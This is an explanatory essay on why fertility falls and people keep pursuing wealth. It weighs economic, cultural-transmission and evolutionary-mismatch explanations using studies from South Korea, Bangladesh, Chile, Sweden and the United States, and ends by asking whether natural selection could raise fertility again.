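The 28% figure applies to couples who had nearly two children on average, whereas South Korea's total fertility rate in 2025 was 0.8. Even if competition had the same proportional effect on younger people, removing it would raise that rate only to about 1.0. The model also leaves out marriage, so it cannot show whether the expected cost of education discourages people from forming couples.

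A rival explanation for low fertility in South Korea is the expectation that mothers will do most of the childcare even when they could earn more than their husbands. Myong, Park and Yi estimated that removing this norm would raise fertility by 11.2%. Kim and colleagues found an increase of only 2.9%, but their model doesn't distinguish mothers from fathers, so they could represent the norm only as a small addition to the time each child takes. This may miss much of the norm's effect.

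They also report that the share of Koreans in their thirties who thought housework was mainly the wife's job fell from 70% in 2008 to roughly 20% in 2022, while fertility was falling. In a 2017 survey about low birth rates, 43% of respondents gave the financial burden of raising a child as the main reason, and 4.3% gave the unequal division of housework and childcare. But opinions about housework can change faster than who does it, so these figures do not rule out the norm as a cause of low fertility. Hannusch and Yum (2026) review other economic explanations for fertility below replacement, including disagreement between spouses, family policies and how labour markets work.

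The effect of any remedy depends on what parents are competing for. In a second version of the model, Kim and colleagues assumed that parents want their children to get into college, where places are limited. A 20% tax on private education raised fertility by 4.8% in the first version and lowered it by 1.0% in the second. The tax reduces competition but makes each child's education more expensive, and in the second version these effects roughly cancelled out.

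Evidence from outside South Korea is weaker. Across high-income countries, Mahler and colleagues found lower fertility where parents worry more about education and practise more intensive parenting. In the United States, they found lower birth rates in regions with stronger competition for college places. Birth rates were also lower in counties with more Facebook friendships between poorer and richer people, which they treat as a sign that poorer parents compare themselves with richer ones. But such friendships may also improve poor children's prospects, which would give parents a reason to invest more in each child even if they made no such comparison. Mahler and colleagues describe this evidence as suggestive and do not claim to have identified a cause.

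### Cultural parents

Imitation could also explain the curfew result. Poorer parents may have spent less because they no longer had to keep up with better-off parents, or because they look to those parents to judge how much tutoring a child needs. The second explanation doesn't require any feeling of rivalry.

Imitation can also spread a preference for small families. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reviews models of how this could happen. They all start from the fact that children inherit genes only from their parents but can pick up preferences from their parents (vertical transmission), other adults of an older generation (oblique) and peers (horizontal). A preference that leads people to have fewer children can therefore still spread if it also makes them more influential.

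Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, argued in the 1980s that status competition and imitation lower fertility as societies modernise. Far fewer people can hold a prestigious position, such as running a company, than can become parents. Competition for these positions favours people who give their time to education and work and so have fewer children. Those who succeed become highly visible and act as "cultural parents" to people who are not their children but adopt their values. Teachers are the clearest case, because their job is to pass on the value of education and they got it by staying in education themselves. Their pupils can learn priorities that lead to small families even if the teachers never recommend having few children.

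A preference for putting career first can persist even if people who hold it have fewer children. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of adults put their careers first and have one child each, while everyone else has three. Because the career-minded stay in education longer, they make up 60% of teachers. If children took their priorities only from their parents, the career-minded share would fall to about 8% in the next generation, counting one parent per child. But if half of all children took their priorities from a teacher, it would rise to about 34%. It would stay at about 20% if roughly a quarter of children followed a teacher. Genes whose carriers had a third as many children as everyone else would quickly become rare.

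Prestige bias, a related idea, is the tendency to copy people whom others respect. Someone learning to fish may not be able to tell why one man catches more than the rest, so it makes sense to copy his nets, his hours and his favourite spot. Copying irrelevant details, such as his hat, does little harm. Natural selection could favour this habit because it usually spreads useful skills without each learner having to test them. It can also spread behaviour that has nothing to do with success or that lowers fitness. People who admire a successful lawyer may copy her work habits and also marry late and have two children, as she did.

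However, prestige bias spreads whatever family size prestigious people have, so it does not always favour small families. Anyone who copied high-earning Swedish men would have a larger family. Educated people still have fewer children in many places, so the theory can explain low fertility there if people mainly copy the educated. But it doesn't predict whether they will copy the educated or the rich.

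### Fewer relatives, more schooling

Lesley Newson and her colleagues proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on prestige. Relatives share genes, so they gain some fitness from one another's children. The researchers therefore assume that people are slightly more likely to encourage childbearing when talking to relatives than when talking to others. In their model, this weak bias, together with natural selection, can maintain a norm of large families in a village where most conversations are among relatives.

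Economic development brings people into contact with unrelated classmates, colleagues and neighbours, who encourage them to have children less than relatives do. They in turn give others less encouragement, so the norm for family size can shift over several generations without anyone deciding to change it. This explanation has an advantage over prestige bias because the decline can begin without an admired group that already has small families.

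Its main weakness is the assumption that relatives encourage people to have children. Colleran points out that relatives often have conflicting interests and that their measured effects on fertility vary widely. A grandmother who already looks after several grandchildren may not encourage her children to have another.

Some supporting evidence comes from rural Poland. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* (Varas Enríquez, McKerracher and Montalva Rivera, 2022) reviews earlier research and reports that kin networks there were less dense where households were more integrated into markets, which appears to have helped a preference for small families spread. Markets also bring jobs and new reasons to stay at school, so we cannot tell from this pattern how much relatives' influence mattered on its own.

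In other models, schooling changes whom children learn from. Ihara and Feldman (2004) assumed that parents pass on preferences about education and that, as average education rises, children learn more from teachers and other adults and less from their parents. They found that if parents are even slightly biased towards passing on a preference for education, a preference for small families can spread with it, faster than it could through parents alone.

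In the invented example about teachers, the career-minded share falls from 20% to 13% in a generation if only a tenth of children follow a teacher, but rises to 34% if half do. The same preference can therefore die out in a society with few schools and spread in one with many.

Kendal, Ihara and Feldman (2005) modelled how a preference for contraception spreads between peers. It spreads faster when the average level of education is higher. Natural selection opposes the spread because it favours people who have more children, and conformity opposes it because most people at first follow a norm of large families. The preference can spread even against strong natural selection if peers influence one another enough and conformity is weak. The more that parents pass on a preference for education, the less peer influence is needed.

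Conformity delays the spread of contraception at first but can speed it up later. People who follow the majority avoid contraception while few others use it, and adopt it once enough others do. The number of users therefore rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

Borenstein, Kendal and Feldman (2006) extended the model to several groups in contact with one another. A group with little education could start having small families earlier than it would in isolation, because its members met people from groups where a preference for them was already common. This fits how fertility declines have spread to neighbouring populations at lower and lower levels of development, especially where people share a language, religion or ethnic identity. It also fits the earlier finding that declines elsewhere help predict when a country's decline will start.

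The cost of children alone does not easily explain the role of a shared language. But people who share a language may also trade with one another and work in the same labour market, so their costs and opportunities may change together.

Some models in this family also produce a delay between the fall in deaths and the fall in births, as in most real transitions, if education is assumed to reduce mortality. The delay disappears if average education doesn't affect how fast preferences spread. The match with real transitions therefore supports the models only if schooling actually changes who learns from whom, as well as what they learn.

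Colleran notes that these models usually assume that everyone has the same access to information and is free to act on their preferences, and often leave out differences in wealth. The models also tend to equate using contraception with wanting few children. But in sub-Saharan Africa, people who use contraception often have more children than people who do not, since they may use it to space births.

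### Who had small families first?

The main objection to models of imitation is that many of them assume part of what they are supposed to explain. They usually work only if high-status people already have few children. Before the demographic transition, high-status people generally had more children than others, so anyone who copied them would have learned to want a large family. Something else must first have led high-status people to have fewer children.

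Colleran replies that the models explain how low fertility spreads, and that its origin may have different causes. This is reasonable, since a model can correctly describe how an infection spreads without explaining how the first patient caught it. But separating spread from origin limits what imitation can explain. If the spread of low fertility depended on a change in costs among the rich, imitation might explain why poorer people followed sooner than their own circumstances would suggest, but not why fertility fell at all.

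Boyd and Richerson's argument partly explains how low fertility originated, because competition for influential positions gives ambitious people a reason to postpone or avoid having children. But such positions were scarce in the past too, and chiefs and large landowners generally had more children than their neighbours. The argument therefore works only if modern positions require a different sort of sacrifice. Long education is the obvious candidate, because its benefits come later and it takes up years in which people could otherwise start families, a choice that a man who inherited a farm did not have to make.

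European elites limited their families before everyone else, as the imitation models require. But embodied capital theory predicts the same order, because rich parents were the first to benefit from investing in children. Poorer parents could have independently chosen to have smaller families once they stood to benefit too.

### Comparing the explanations in Bangladesh

Evolutionary researchers had been writing about the demographic transition for three decades by 2009, when Shenk observed in *Testing Three Evolutionary Models of the Demographic Transition* that they had written little about the relative strength of parental investment, mortality risk and copying high-status people. The study compared the three in urban South India. In 2013, Shenk and three colleagues published a larger comparison from Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh where, according to Haq, total fertility fell from 6.7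 to 2.6 births per woman between 1966 and 2010.

The team had records going back to 1966 for about 250,000 people and detailed interviews with nearly 800 women. Medical News Today reports that the team sorted 64 factors related to family size into three groups: the risk of death, the economic costs and benefits of investing in oneself and one's children, and the cultural transmission of norms that favour small families.

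The team then tested which models best accounted for how many children the women had borne and how many had survived. Adding factors to a model never worsens its fit to the data, even if the factors are irrelevant, so statistical methods for comparing models usually reward a close fit and penalise complexity. Economic models did best on both measures. The other two kinds of model also had some support, and the results suggested that several causes had worked together. According to Live Science, declines as rapid as Matlab's probably require all three kinds of cause.

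This is some of the best evidence that economic conditions matter more than norms or mortality, because the same women supplied the data for all the models. But the comparison explains differences between women better than change over time. If every woman in Matlab came to want three fewer children after hearing the same radio programmes, the new norm would account for most of the decline, but it would not predict which women had more children than others. Schooling or income might predict those differences and so appear to be the main cause.

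Contraceptive use in Bangladesh may have changed for almost everyone. Ubaidur Rob, director of the Population Council in Bangladesh, told Haq that women with and without education used contraceptives at the same rate in areas with low fertility. If so, contraception may have made the decline in fertility possible without explaining much about why some women there had more children than others.

If two causes are equally important, the one that researchers measure less accurately will usually appear weaker. A woman can report her schooling and her household's land fairly accurately, but it is harder for her to report whose opinions have influenced her, or what she would have wanted if she had grown up among different people. Mace's caution about loose measures of cultural influence in another Bangladeshi study applies here too.

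Matlab's history since then complicates all three explanations. *Life Course Timing of Mortality Exposure and Fertility Behavior* reports that infant mortality there has fallen from nearly 200 deaths per 1,000 births during epidemics in the 1960s and 1970s to about 25, and that work in the market economy has continued to replace farming. Yet fertility has stayed at about 2.6 births per woman for roughly two decades, partly because women still marry and have their first child young. If fertility responded only to economic change, it would probably have kept falling.

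Another way to compare the explanations is by the timing of births. Varas Enríquez and colleagues studied 6,802 Chilean women born between 1961 and 1970, whose childbearing years fell in the middle of Chile's transition. They reasoned that if economic costs drive the decline, well-off women will establish themselves first, then have a few children close together and stop. If imitation of high-status people drives it, the highest-status group will start late and leave long gaps between births, the next group will do nearly the same, and the poorest will hardly change.

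Chilean women of higher socioeconomic position started having children later, but they had shorter gaps between births, stopped sooner and had fewer children. This pattern is closer to the economic prediction, but it is weak evidence against imitation, because copying other people doesn't require long gaps between births. A woman who copies a doctor with two children born two years apart will have short gaps too. The survey also measured women's position in 2013, when the youngest were in their forties, so having a large family may have lowered the position of some of them.

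### Why economic and cultural explanations are hard to separate

Economic and cultural explanations often predict the same data because people learn about costs and benefits by watching others. A couple deciding whether to pay for secondary school cannot observe what their child would earn with and without it, so they look at the families around them. If they see that educated children from small families get good jobs, they may have a small family too. An economist can call this a response to the return on schooling, a researcher in cultural evolution can call it imitation of successful people, and both descriptions may be accurate.

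Researchers often can't tell what such couples are imitating. Couples may deliberately copy a successful family's size because they think it caused the success, or they may copy its ambitions and working hours and end up with few children as a by-product. In both cases, researchers would see small families spreading from successful people to others.

Schooling is the hardest factor to classify. It raises earnings, which makes a parent's time more valuable, but it also exposes people to teachers, books and friends outside the family. Nurul Alam, who co-wrote the Bangladesh study, told Haq that educated women may learn norms that favour fewer children and may become more aware of the need to invest in their children's education. A study that counts schooling as an economic factor will therefore attribute to economics any effect it has through norms, and counting it as a cultural factor causes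 the opposite error.

Comparing whole communities doesn't remove the ambiguity. Colleran reports that studies of populations late in the transition, including the Polish villages, found strong effects consistent with cultural transmission, but that such effects had been hard to find in early-stage populations. One sign of cultural transmission would be that women with little schooling have fewer children when they live among educated neighbours. But villages with many educated people may also have better jobs and schools, which change the costs for everyone there.

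The lack of a pattern can be ambiguous too. If the few contraceptive users in an area are not clustered among friends, people may not be learning about contraception from one another, or nearly everyone may be conforming to an older norm against it.

Researchers can learn more by comparing groups that face similar prices but have different norms. Old Order Anabaptists, such as the Amish, live in the United States and often have large families while their neighbours have small ones. General wage levels and land prices cannot explain this difference. The difference fits the idea that people in closed communities mostly hear the same views about family size throughout their lives. But their norms also affect fertility partly by changing what a child costs. These communities limit formal schooling, so their children cost less to educate and have less to gain from the kind of investment that other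 American parents make.

Surveys of how many children people consider ideal also help separate the explanations. Mahler and colleagues report that the ideal in the United States has stayed close to 2.5 children since the 1970s, though it should have fallen if a norm of smaller families had spread. Actual fertility has been well below the ideal for most of that period, and the gap has widened since 2007. Mahler and colleagues conclude that costs or constraints have changed, rather than norms about the ideal family.

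The surveys are evidence against the spread of a smaller ideal family size in the United States in recent decades, but they do not rule out other kinds of imitation. People may have learned from one another that they should have a degree, a secure job and a house before starting a family, or that a good parent pays for music lessons and drives to weekend matches. Such standards could still reduce births by making each child more expensive.

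## Why do people still pursue wealth rather than more children?

The cost of raising children, competition for status and learned standards can all lead people to have fewer children without making them want less money. A couple who have stopped at two children could also stop working overtime, but many don't. One explanation is that natural selection favored a desire for wealth and status when these led to more surviving children, and the desire remains even though they no longer do. People may also want wealth simply because it helps them get almost anything else, or because they learn from their society to value it.

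### A drive that outlived its effect

In 1979, William Irons predicted that people who succeed at the goals their culture values will have the most reproductive success, provided that people strive for those goals. In *Two Decades of a New Paradigm*, Irons and Cronk list the link between striving for status and reproductive success among the original questions of human behavioural ecology. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found a positive correlation between status and reproductive success across 33 non-industrial societies, which broadly supports the prediction for men.

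Smithsonian Magazine's *Evolving a Better Bank Balance* describes research at Newcastle University in which richer men had more children. The researchers explained that men strive for wealth and status "in order to convert these achievements into reproductive success". This may be why selection favoured the striving, but the correlation would be the same whatever the men's own reasons for seeking wealth were.

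In a 1998 review, Monique Borgerhoff Mulder identified three evolutionary explanations of low fertility, as Sear, Lawson and colleagues (2016) recount in *Understanding variation in human fertility*. They were a long-run reproductive benefit from small families, cultural evolution, and mismatch. The Uppsala records are strong evidence against a long-run benefit, and the idea of an inherited drive for wealth is a mismatch explanation.

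Kaplan's embodied capital theory is the most developed version. According to Sear and colleagues, Kaplan argued that little now limits parents' inherited tendency to invest in their children, because nearly all children survive and few people are too poor to reproduce. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that people produce and consume more wealth than would maximise their fitness. Psychologists have proposed similar explanations that give more weight to rank. Lim, Li and colleagues suggest in *Desire for social status affects marital and reproductive attitudes* that the desire for status has become stronger in industrial societies and affects how people feel about marriage and children. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* describes investing in careers and education as adaptive under ancestral conditions, where it should eventually have improved people's chances of finding a partner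 and raising children.

An example shows how such a drive could evolve and later reduce the number of children people have. Suppose people have ten units of effort to spend. Each unit spent on gaining wealth leads to 0.4 surviving children, and each unit spent directly on having and raising children leads to 0.3. People who spend everything on wealth leave four children and those who spend everything on children leave three, so selection favours the wealth-seekers. If wealth then stops leading to children, the wealth-seekers leave none and the others still leave three, but the wealth-seekers don't notice anything wrong because they are still getting the wealth they want.

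Seeking wealth becomes the losing strategy once the return on wealth falls below 0.3, so the return does not have to reach zero. A fall to zero would be more extreme than anything in the historical record, and richer Swedish men still have more children than poorer ones.

In this example, people who wanted descendants and knew the figures would have sought wealth only while it brought more children. They would have left four children at first and three later, never fewer than the wealth-seekers. An evolutionary explanation therefore has to account for why selection didn't produce such people.

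### Why selection would reward the steps along the way

Economists have studied this question using utility, a measure of how much a person wants or enjoys something. The number of children a person has is a poor guide to which choices work because, as Robson (2001) points out in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, each individual has too few offspring to learn from.

Suppose a mother tries two ways of feeding her children. With one, 60% of children survive, and with the other, 50% do. If she raises three children each way, the worse method will do at least as well as the better one about 56% of the time. But if she compared how much food each method brings in every day, she would soon know which was better.

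In Robson's model, people choose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. Each choice yields some amount of food or other consumption, which affects how fast they have offspring. People who value the consumption itself can follow a simple rule that maximises their expected number of offspring, while people who wait to see how many offspring result will make more mistakes. An inherited liking for food therefore substitutes for experience that no single person could gather.

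Robson compares this with the chess program Deep Blue. The program could not follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it scored positions by the pieces left and their arrangement. Those scores could come from many completed games and reflect how much each feature contributed to winning. Tastes are also more compact than instructions. With 100 possible meals, a separate instruction for each pair would take 4,950 instructions, while scoring each meal by how good it tastes would take only 100 scores.

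*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) starts instead from the errors people make in judging consequences. In its model, a person can accept or reject an opportunity, such as a meal. Accepting gives a probability p of surviving to reproduce, and rejecting gives a probability q. The best rule for fitness is to accept whenever p is greater than q. But the person sees only noisy signs of both probabilities, and interprets every sign by the same rule even though some are more reliable than others.

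Selection can shape two rewards in this model. Success brings a utility of 1, and the act of accepting brings a utility of y. The person accepts if

y + (estimated p − estimated q) > 0.

If people interpreted the signs perfectly, the best value of y would be zero, and they would eat only because they knew it helped them survive. Samuelson and Swinkels show that if people interpret the signs imperfectly, some other value of y will almost always do better.

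Suppose a meal would raise someone's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, but the person, who has never lived through a famine, wrongly thinks that fetching and eating it would lower that chance by 2 points. The person would leave the meal if eating gave no pleasure, but would eat it if the pleasure counted for as much as a 3-point gain in survival. The same pleasure would also lead someone to eat a meal that really did lower the chance of survival by 2 points. The strength of pleasure that selection favors therefore depends on which of these mistakes is more common when people are nearly undecided.

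Selection could have corrected the beliefs instead, but this is much harder. If some people like carrots slightly more than others, selection can favour whichever taste works best, however complicated the way carrots improve health. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and everything it does would take far more trial and error. Similarly, Samuelson and Swinkels note that selection can easily strengthen sexual desire but not easily produce people born knowing that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth.

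In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) argue that natural selection can, over many generations, build information about stable facts, such as the value of fatty food, into people's preferences. Only the individual can find out local facts, such as where the game is today. They prove that, under certain assumptions, people will make the best possible use of both kinds of information if they want offspring and also get extra utility from actions such as eating. In their examples, the extra weight on an action depends on how precise the inherited information is compared with the individual's own. People with such preferences would give up some expected offspring for more food. Rayo and Robson cite the demographic transition as dramatic evidence that people do trade offspring for other goods.

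This result explains why people would want things besides children, but not why they would want so few children, because the utility in the theorem still includes offspring. Rayo and Robson note that the same preferences could also be written in terms of actions and circumstances, without mentioning offspring, so the mathematics does not determine what people consciously want.

All of these models describe the best design that selection could reach under given constraints, not the route it took. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios ignore useful ideas from other evolutionary work, and that taking these seriously gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. But the argument about small samples does not depend much on such details, because any animal with only a few offspring will learn slowly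 by counting them.

### Money as a means to almost anything

The theory explains a liking for food or sex better than a liking for money, because money is recent and most people understand very well what it does.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection only needs to reward an action for the part of its value that people don't already understand. In their example, someone who likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it doesn't need a separate liking for courtship. By the same reasoning, someone who likes food, comfort and company and knows what money buys doesn't need a separate liking for money.

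Rayo and Robson agree that people want money as a means, and call it perhaps the clearest example of such a desire. Jeremy Bentham listed wealth among the simple pleasures, but defended the choice by pointing to what money can buy. Rayo and Robson also cite brain scans in which responses to money and to sex were similar but subtly different, and they take the difference to reflect money's role as a means. The scans are weak evidence, because two things that people want for their own sake could also produce different responses.

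If wealth is a means to many different ends, people's continued pursuit of it needs little further explanation. Someone who wants to retire early, fund a hospital or raise four children has reason to earn more. It would also make sense for the desire for money to survive the fall in births, since there are now far more other things to spend it on. Kaplan and colleagues list spending on consumer goods among the reasons people postpone having children and limit the size of their families.

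But if people want money for a larger house or a better car, we still need to explain why they want those things. Part of the reason is probably rank. Rayo and Robson mention a list of things people want for their own sake that includes prestige along with food and sex. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* proposes 15 kinds of goal that benefited our ancestors, including having other people recognise one's status.

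An inherited desire for rank is more plausible than an inherited desire for wealth itself. Until about 10,000 years ago, all humans were foragers, who could store little wealth outside their own bodies. They could still gain influence or a reputation for hunting, and in von Rueden and Jaeggi's data these correlated with reproductive success about as strongly as material wealth did. People may therefore want money only as a means to other goals, and one of the main ones, rank, may be a goal that evolved through natural selection.

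### Why the target keeps moving

People who wanted money only for a fixed set of comforts would stop pursuing more once they could afford them. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2005) suggest why satisfaction might not last. They treat happiness as a tool for comparing options that has two limits: the brain can produce only so much happiness or unhappiness, and people cannot detect very small differences in how happy they expect an option to make them.

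Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 100, and people cannot detect a difference of less than 2 points. If the scale covers everything from no fruit to 1,000 pieces, 10 more pieces add only 1 point, and a forager won't notice them. If it covers only 450 to 550 pieces, the same 10 pieces add 10 points. The narrow scale is better for someone who usually finds about 500 pieces. But if that person moves to a valley where everyone finds 800, every option will score 100 until the scale moves up. Rayo and Becker compare this adjustment of the scale to the pupil of an eye, which opens in the dark to make faint differences visible.

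In Rayo and Becker's model, the best arrangement makes people fully happy if they do better than a reference point and not at all happy if they do worse. In the case they analyse most closely, the reference point is what the person should expect to achieve, given all available information. Past success raises the reference point because it shows what the person can do. Neighbours' success raises it too, because a neighbour's full basket of fruit is evidence that fruit is plentiful.

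The comparison with neighbours can therefore arise without rivalry or a limited number of positions. If the neighbours become richer and stay richer, the person is less happy at first but eventually gets used to it.

Rayo and Becker include wealth among the goals that presumably favoured reproduction in ancestral environments, along with health, sex and the well-being of friends and relatives. Their argument that people judge wealth against a moving reference point explains why people several times richer than their grandparents still want more. The argument would still hold if wealth were only a means to other goals, provided that people judge what it brings them in the same way.

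People may also fail to foresee how soon they will adjust to a higher income. Robson and Samuelson (2011) discuss how the utility that guides a decision can differ from the utility a person experiences afterwards, and how people tend to overestimate how closely their future preferences will resemble their present ones. Someone who makes this mistake can work for a pay rise, enjoy it less than expected and then work just as hard for the next.

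*We Moderns Are Status-Mad* proposes that people evolved to judge their relative status by their absolute income or wealth. If so, economic growth would make most people feel like members of an elite and take on an elite's concerns. On Rayo and Becker's account, by contrast, growth that everyone shares would soon stop feeling like success.

### Learning what to want

Alternatively, people may pursue wealth because their society admires it. Sear and colleagues suggest that humans have good reason to copy others in reproductive matters, because births are too rare and demanding for people to learn much by trial and error. This is close to Robson's argument about small samples. When experience is scarce, selection can produce an inborn taste or favour people who pick up their tastes from others.

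Learning explains why the marks of success vary so much. A Gabbra herder wants camels or cattle, a Polish farmer may want land, and an office worker in Seoul may want a degree from a particular university. Irons's original prediction allowed for this variation, since it concerned whatever goals a culture valued.

Learning is a weaker explanation for what these societies have in common. Rayo and Becker cite evidence that young children, and people in every known culture, compare themselves with their peers and get used to what they have. If people learned these habits entirely from their society, some society would probably lack them. People could therefore inherit the tendency to compare but learn what to compare.

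Rayo and Robson provide some support for such a mixture. In an extension of their model, selection favours people who give weight to others' choices. They connect this with prepared learning, in which an animal learns some associations much more easily than others. A child could be born ready to learn what earns respect without having an innate desire for money.

### Windfalls, savings and working hours

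Lottery wins provide a test of why people pursue wealth. Winners should work less if wealth is only a means to a limited set of ends, but those with a strong drive to accumulate, or to keep rising in their profession, should carry on working.

The Swedish lottery data that Cesarini and colleagues used to study births also show how winning affected earnings. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) found that winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize, so a person who won $140,000 would earn roughly $1,500 less a year. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) found a larger response in the United States, where household earnings fell by a little over 2% of the prize each year.

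These responses show that people treat money partly as a substitute for work, as we would expect if money is a means to other ends. Winners who kept working did not necessarily have any special drive, because $140,000 spread over 30 years is less than $5,000 a year before interest, which few people could live on. Winners of very large prizes would provide a better test, but even they might keep working because they like their colleagues.

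Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) surveyed Massachusetts lottery winners who received their prizes in yearly instalments (*Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*). Winners' earnings from work fell by about 11 cents for each dollar of the yearly payment. After receiving about half of their prizes, they had saved roughly 16% of the money. People who wanted to accumulate wealth for its own sake would presumably have saved more, although some saving is sensible for anyone whose payments will eventually end.

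In *Savings of the Elderly and Desired Bequests* (1987), Michael Hurd found that older Americans with children did not hold on to their wealth any more than those without. This is evidence against the idea that people keep wealth mainly to pass it on to their children. It fits an inherited drive for wealth that continues even in people with no descendants to benefit, but it also fits ordinary caution, because nobody knows how long they will live or what care they will need. In *Why Do the Elderly Save?* (2010), De Nardi, French and Jones found that medical costs, which rise steeply with age, explain much of why older Americans spend their savings slowly.

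Other researchers have asked people directly whether they care about relative income. In *Is More Always Better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same, so the higher income would buy twice as much. About half chose the $50,000. Respondents cared much less about whether their holidays were longer than other people's.

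The answers suggest that many people want income for more than what it buys. This counts against the simplest version of the general-means explanation, in which people care only about goods, and against the proposal that people judge their rank by absolute income. The evidence is not decisive, because the choice was hypothetical and the respondents were all from one university. Some may also have suspected that the best houses would still go to the highest earners, despite what they were told about prices. The answers also don't show whether people inherited a preference for relative income or learned it at a competitive university.

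The longest-running evidence is on working hours. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes forecast that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that a fifteen-hour working week might be enough. He was right about income, as American output per person is now roughly seven times its 1930 level. But American workers still average about 1,800 hours a year, or 35 a week. Huberman and Minns's *The Times They Are Not Changin'* (2007) estimates that they averaged about 2,300 hours in 1929. Working hours have fallen only about a third of the way to Keynes's fifteen-hour week.

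Keynes distinguished between needs that people feel regardless of what others have and needs that they feel only because meeting them puts them above others. He thought the second kind might be insatiable. If so, it helps explain why people still work longer hours than he predicted. The long hours could also be explained by people wanting wealth as a general means to other things, since money now buys things it could not buy in 1930, such as a seat on a jet, antibiotics or a computer.

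Differences between countries are harder to attribute to human nature. German workers average about 1,340 hours a year, some 460 fewer than Americans. A shared inherited drive cannot explain that difference on its own. Germany's higher share of part-time workers accounts for some of it, and taxes, labour laws and holiday customs may account for much of the rest. Since laws and taxes can change behaviour without changing people's values, the difference is not clear evidence of social learning either.

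### Most people want about two children

Most people want both wealth and children, so the contrast between the two desires can be overstated. Mahler and colleagues report that the average ideal in the United States has stayed near 2.5 children for decades. In *Two Is Best?*, Sobotka and Beaujouan (2014) found that a two-child ideal predominates in Europe. Sear and colleagues report that women in low-fertility populations tend to want more children than they end up having.

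Actual fertility is well below these ideals. *Fears and desires* reports that the total fertility rate averaged 1.43 across OECD countries in 2023, and that Türkiye's fell from 2.38 in 2001 to 1.48 in 2024. Some of the gap comes from postponement, which temporarily lowers the total fertility rate. To avoid that problem, *The Gap Between Lifetime Fertility Intentions and Completed Fertility in Europe and the United States* (Beaujouan and Berghammer, 2019) compares the number of children women born in the early 1970s had intended to have with the number their generation eventually had. Completed families were generally smaller than intended. Kaplan and colleagues argue that people who start late may run out of time.

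However, Sear and colleagues report estimates that nearly half of pregnancies in Europe and the United States are unplanned. Some people therefore have children they did not intend, while others never have the children they wanted, and neither group is visible in the average number of children.

If everyone had the number of children they wanted, it would make a large difference to population size, but the evolutionary puzzle would mostly remain. Raising fertility from 1.43 to 2 would mean about 40% more births. According to Sear and colleagues, Hutterite women in the early twentieth century averaged almost 11 children each, so people who want two are still choosing far fewer than they could have.

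Samuelson and Swinkels's reasoning suggests why selection might have left the desire for a large family fairly weak. When contraception was unreliable or absent, people who liked sex and cared for their babies would have had many children without aiming for any particular number, so a strong desire for eight would have added little. Now that contraception is reliable, the number of children people want matters far more.

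Ted Bergstrom, quoted in *Biased Birth Rates*, describes another possible explanation, which he credits to Barkow and Burley. Partners have conflicting genetic interests, so selection may have led women to want fewer children than would be best for their own fitness, and men to want more. The number a couple had would then depend on which partner had more influence. As women gained bargaining power and better contraception, births would fall.

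Bergstrom's evidence includes surveys in Malaysia, where husbands want more children than their wives do, and couples have fewer children when the wife has more bargaining power. In Brazil, couples tend to have fewer children when the wife has a larger share of income from sources other than work. But if men had evolved to want more children than is good for their fitness, they should want very large families in rich countries too, and European men generally say their ideal is about two children, much as women do. Conflict between partners may explain some differences between couples, but it can't easily explain why both partners now want so few children.

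The reasons people give for wanting children may matter more. *Psychological fertility motivations and short-term fertility plans among partnered Chinese adults* reports that support in old age and help with work have become less important, while companionship and emotional fulfilment have become more important. In earlier studies, people who valued children for practical support or to continue the family line tended to want or have more of them. Emotional reasons had no consistent relation to family size, and in some studies they were associated with smaller families. A plausible explanation is that one or two children can provide much of the companionship a parent wants, but more children can do more farm work.

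Nobody yet knows how much of the desire for wealth is inherited, how much is learned and how much is a reasonable response to what money can do. The same behaviour often fits all three explanations. A surgeon who works late may be seeking rank, copying older surgeons or saving for a house, and might truthfully give any of these reasons. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that a conflict between what people choose and what they wish they had chosen can itself increase fitness, so even regret would not show that a drive is mismatched with modern conditions.

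The psychology behind the desire for children is no better understood. McAllister, Pepper and colleagues (2016), in *The evolved psychological mechanisms of fertility motivation*, found that most research on it only measures how fertility varies with social, economic and ecological conditions. They recommend experiments, which can distinguish causes from correlations, but note that existing experiments include few people outside rich Western countries. An experiment can show whether thinking about status or money changes how many children people say they want, but it would take decades longer to learn whether it changes how many they have.

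## Could natural selection raise fertility again?

People who want more children tend to have more. If they pass on that wish, through their genes or upbringing, it will be more common in the next generation. Fertility may therefore rise again. *What if fertility decline is not permanent?* makes this case against the common assumption that the decline is irreversible.

Suppose half of all women have one child and half have three. The average is two, but three-quarters of the children grow up in three-child families, so the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children. If each daughter had as many children as her mother, the next generation of women would average 2.5 children, whereas if the number were unrelated to her mother's, the average would stay at two.

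### How far family size runs in families

People with more siblings tend to have somewhat more children themselves. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes research on the British upper classes in the late nineteenth century that found correlations of 0.04 to 0.21 between the number of children mothers had and the number their daughters had. Most later studies of developed countries found that the link held steady or grew stronger during the twentieth century. France is an exception. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that, after adjustment for socioeconomic factors, the link there was only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s.

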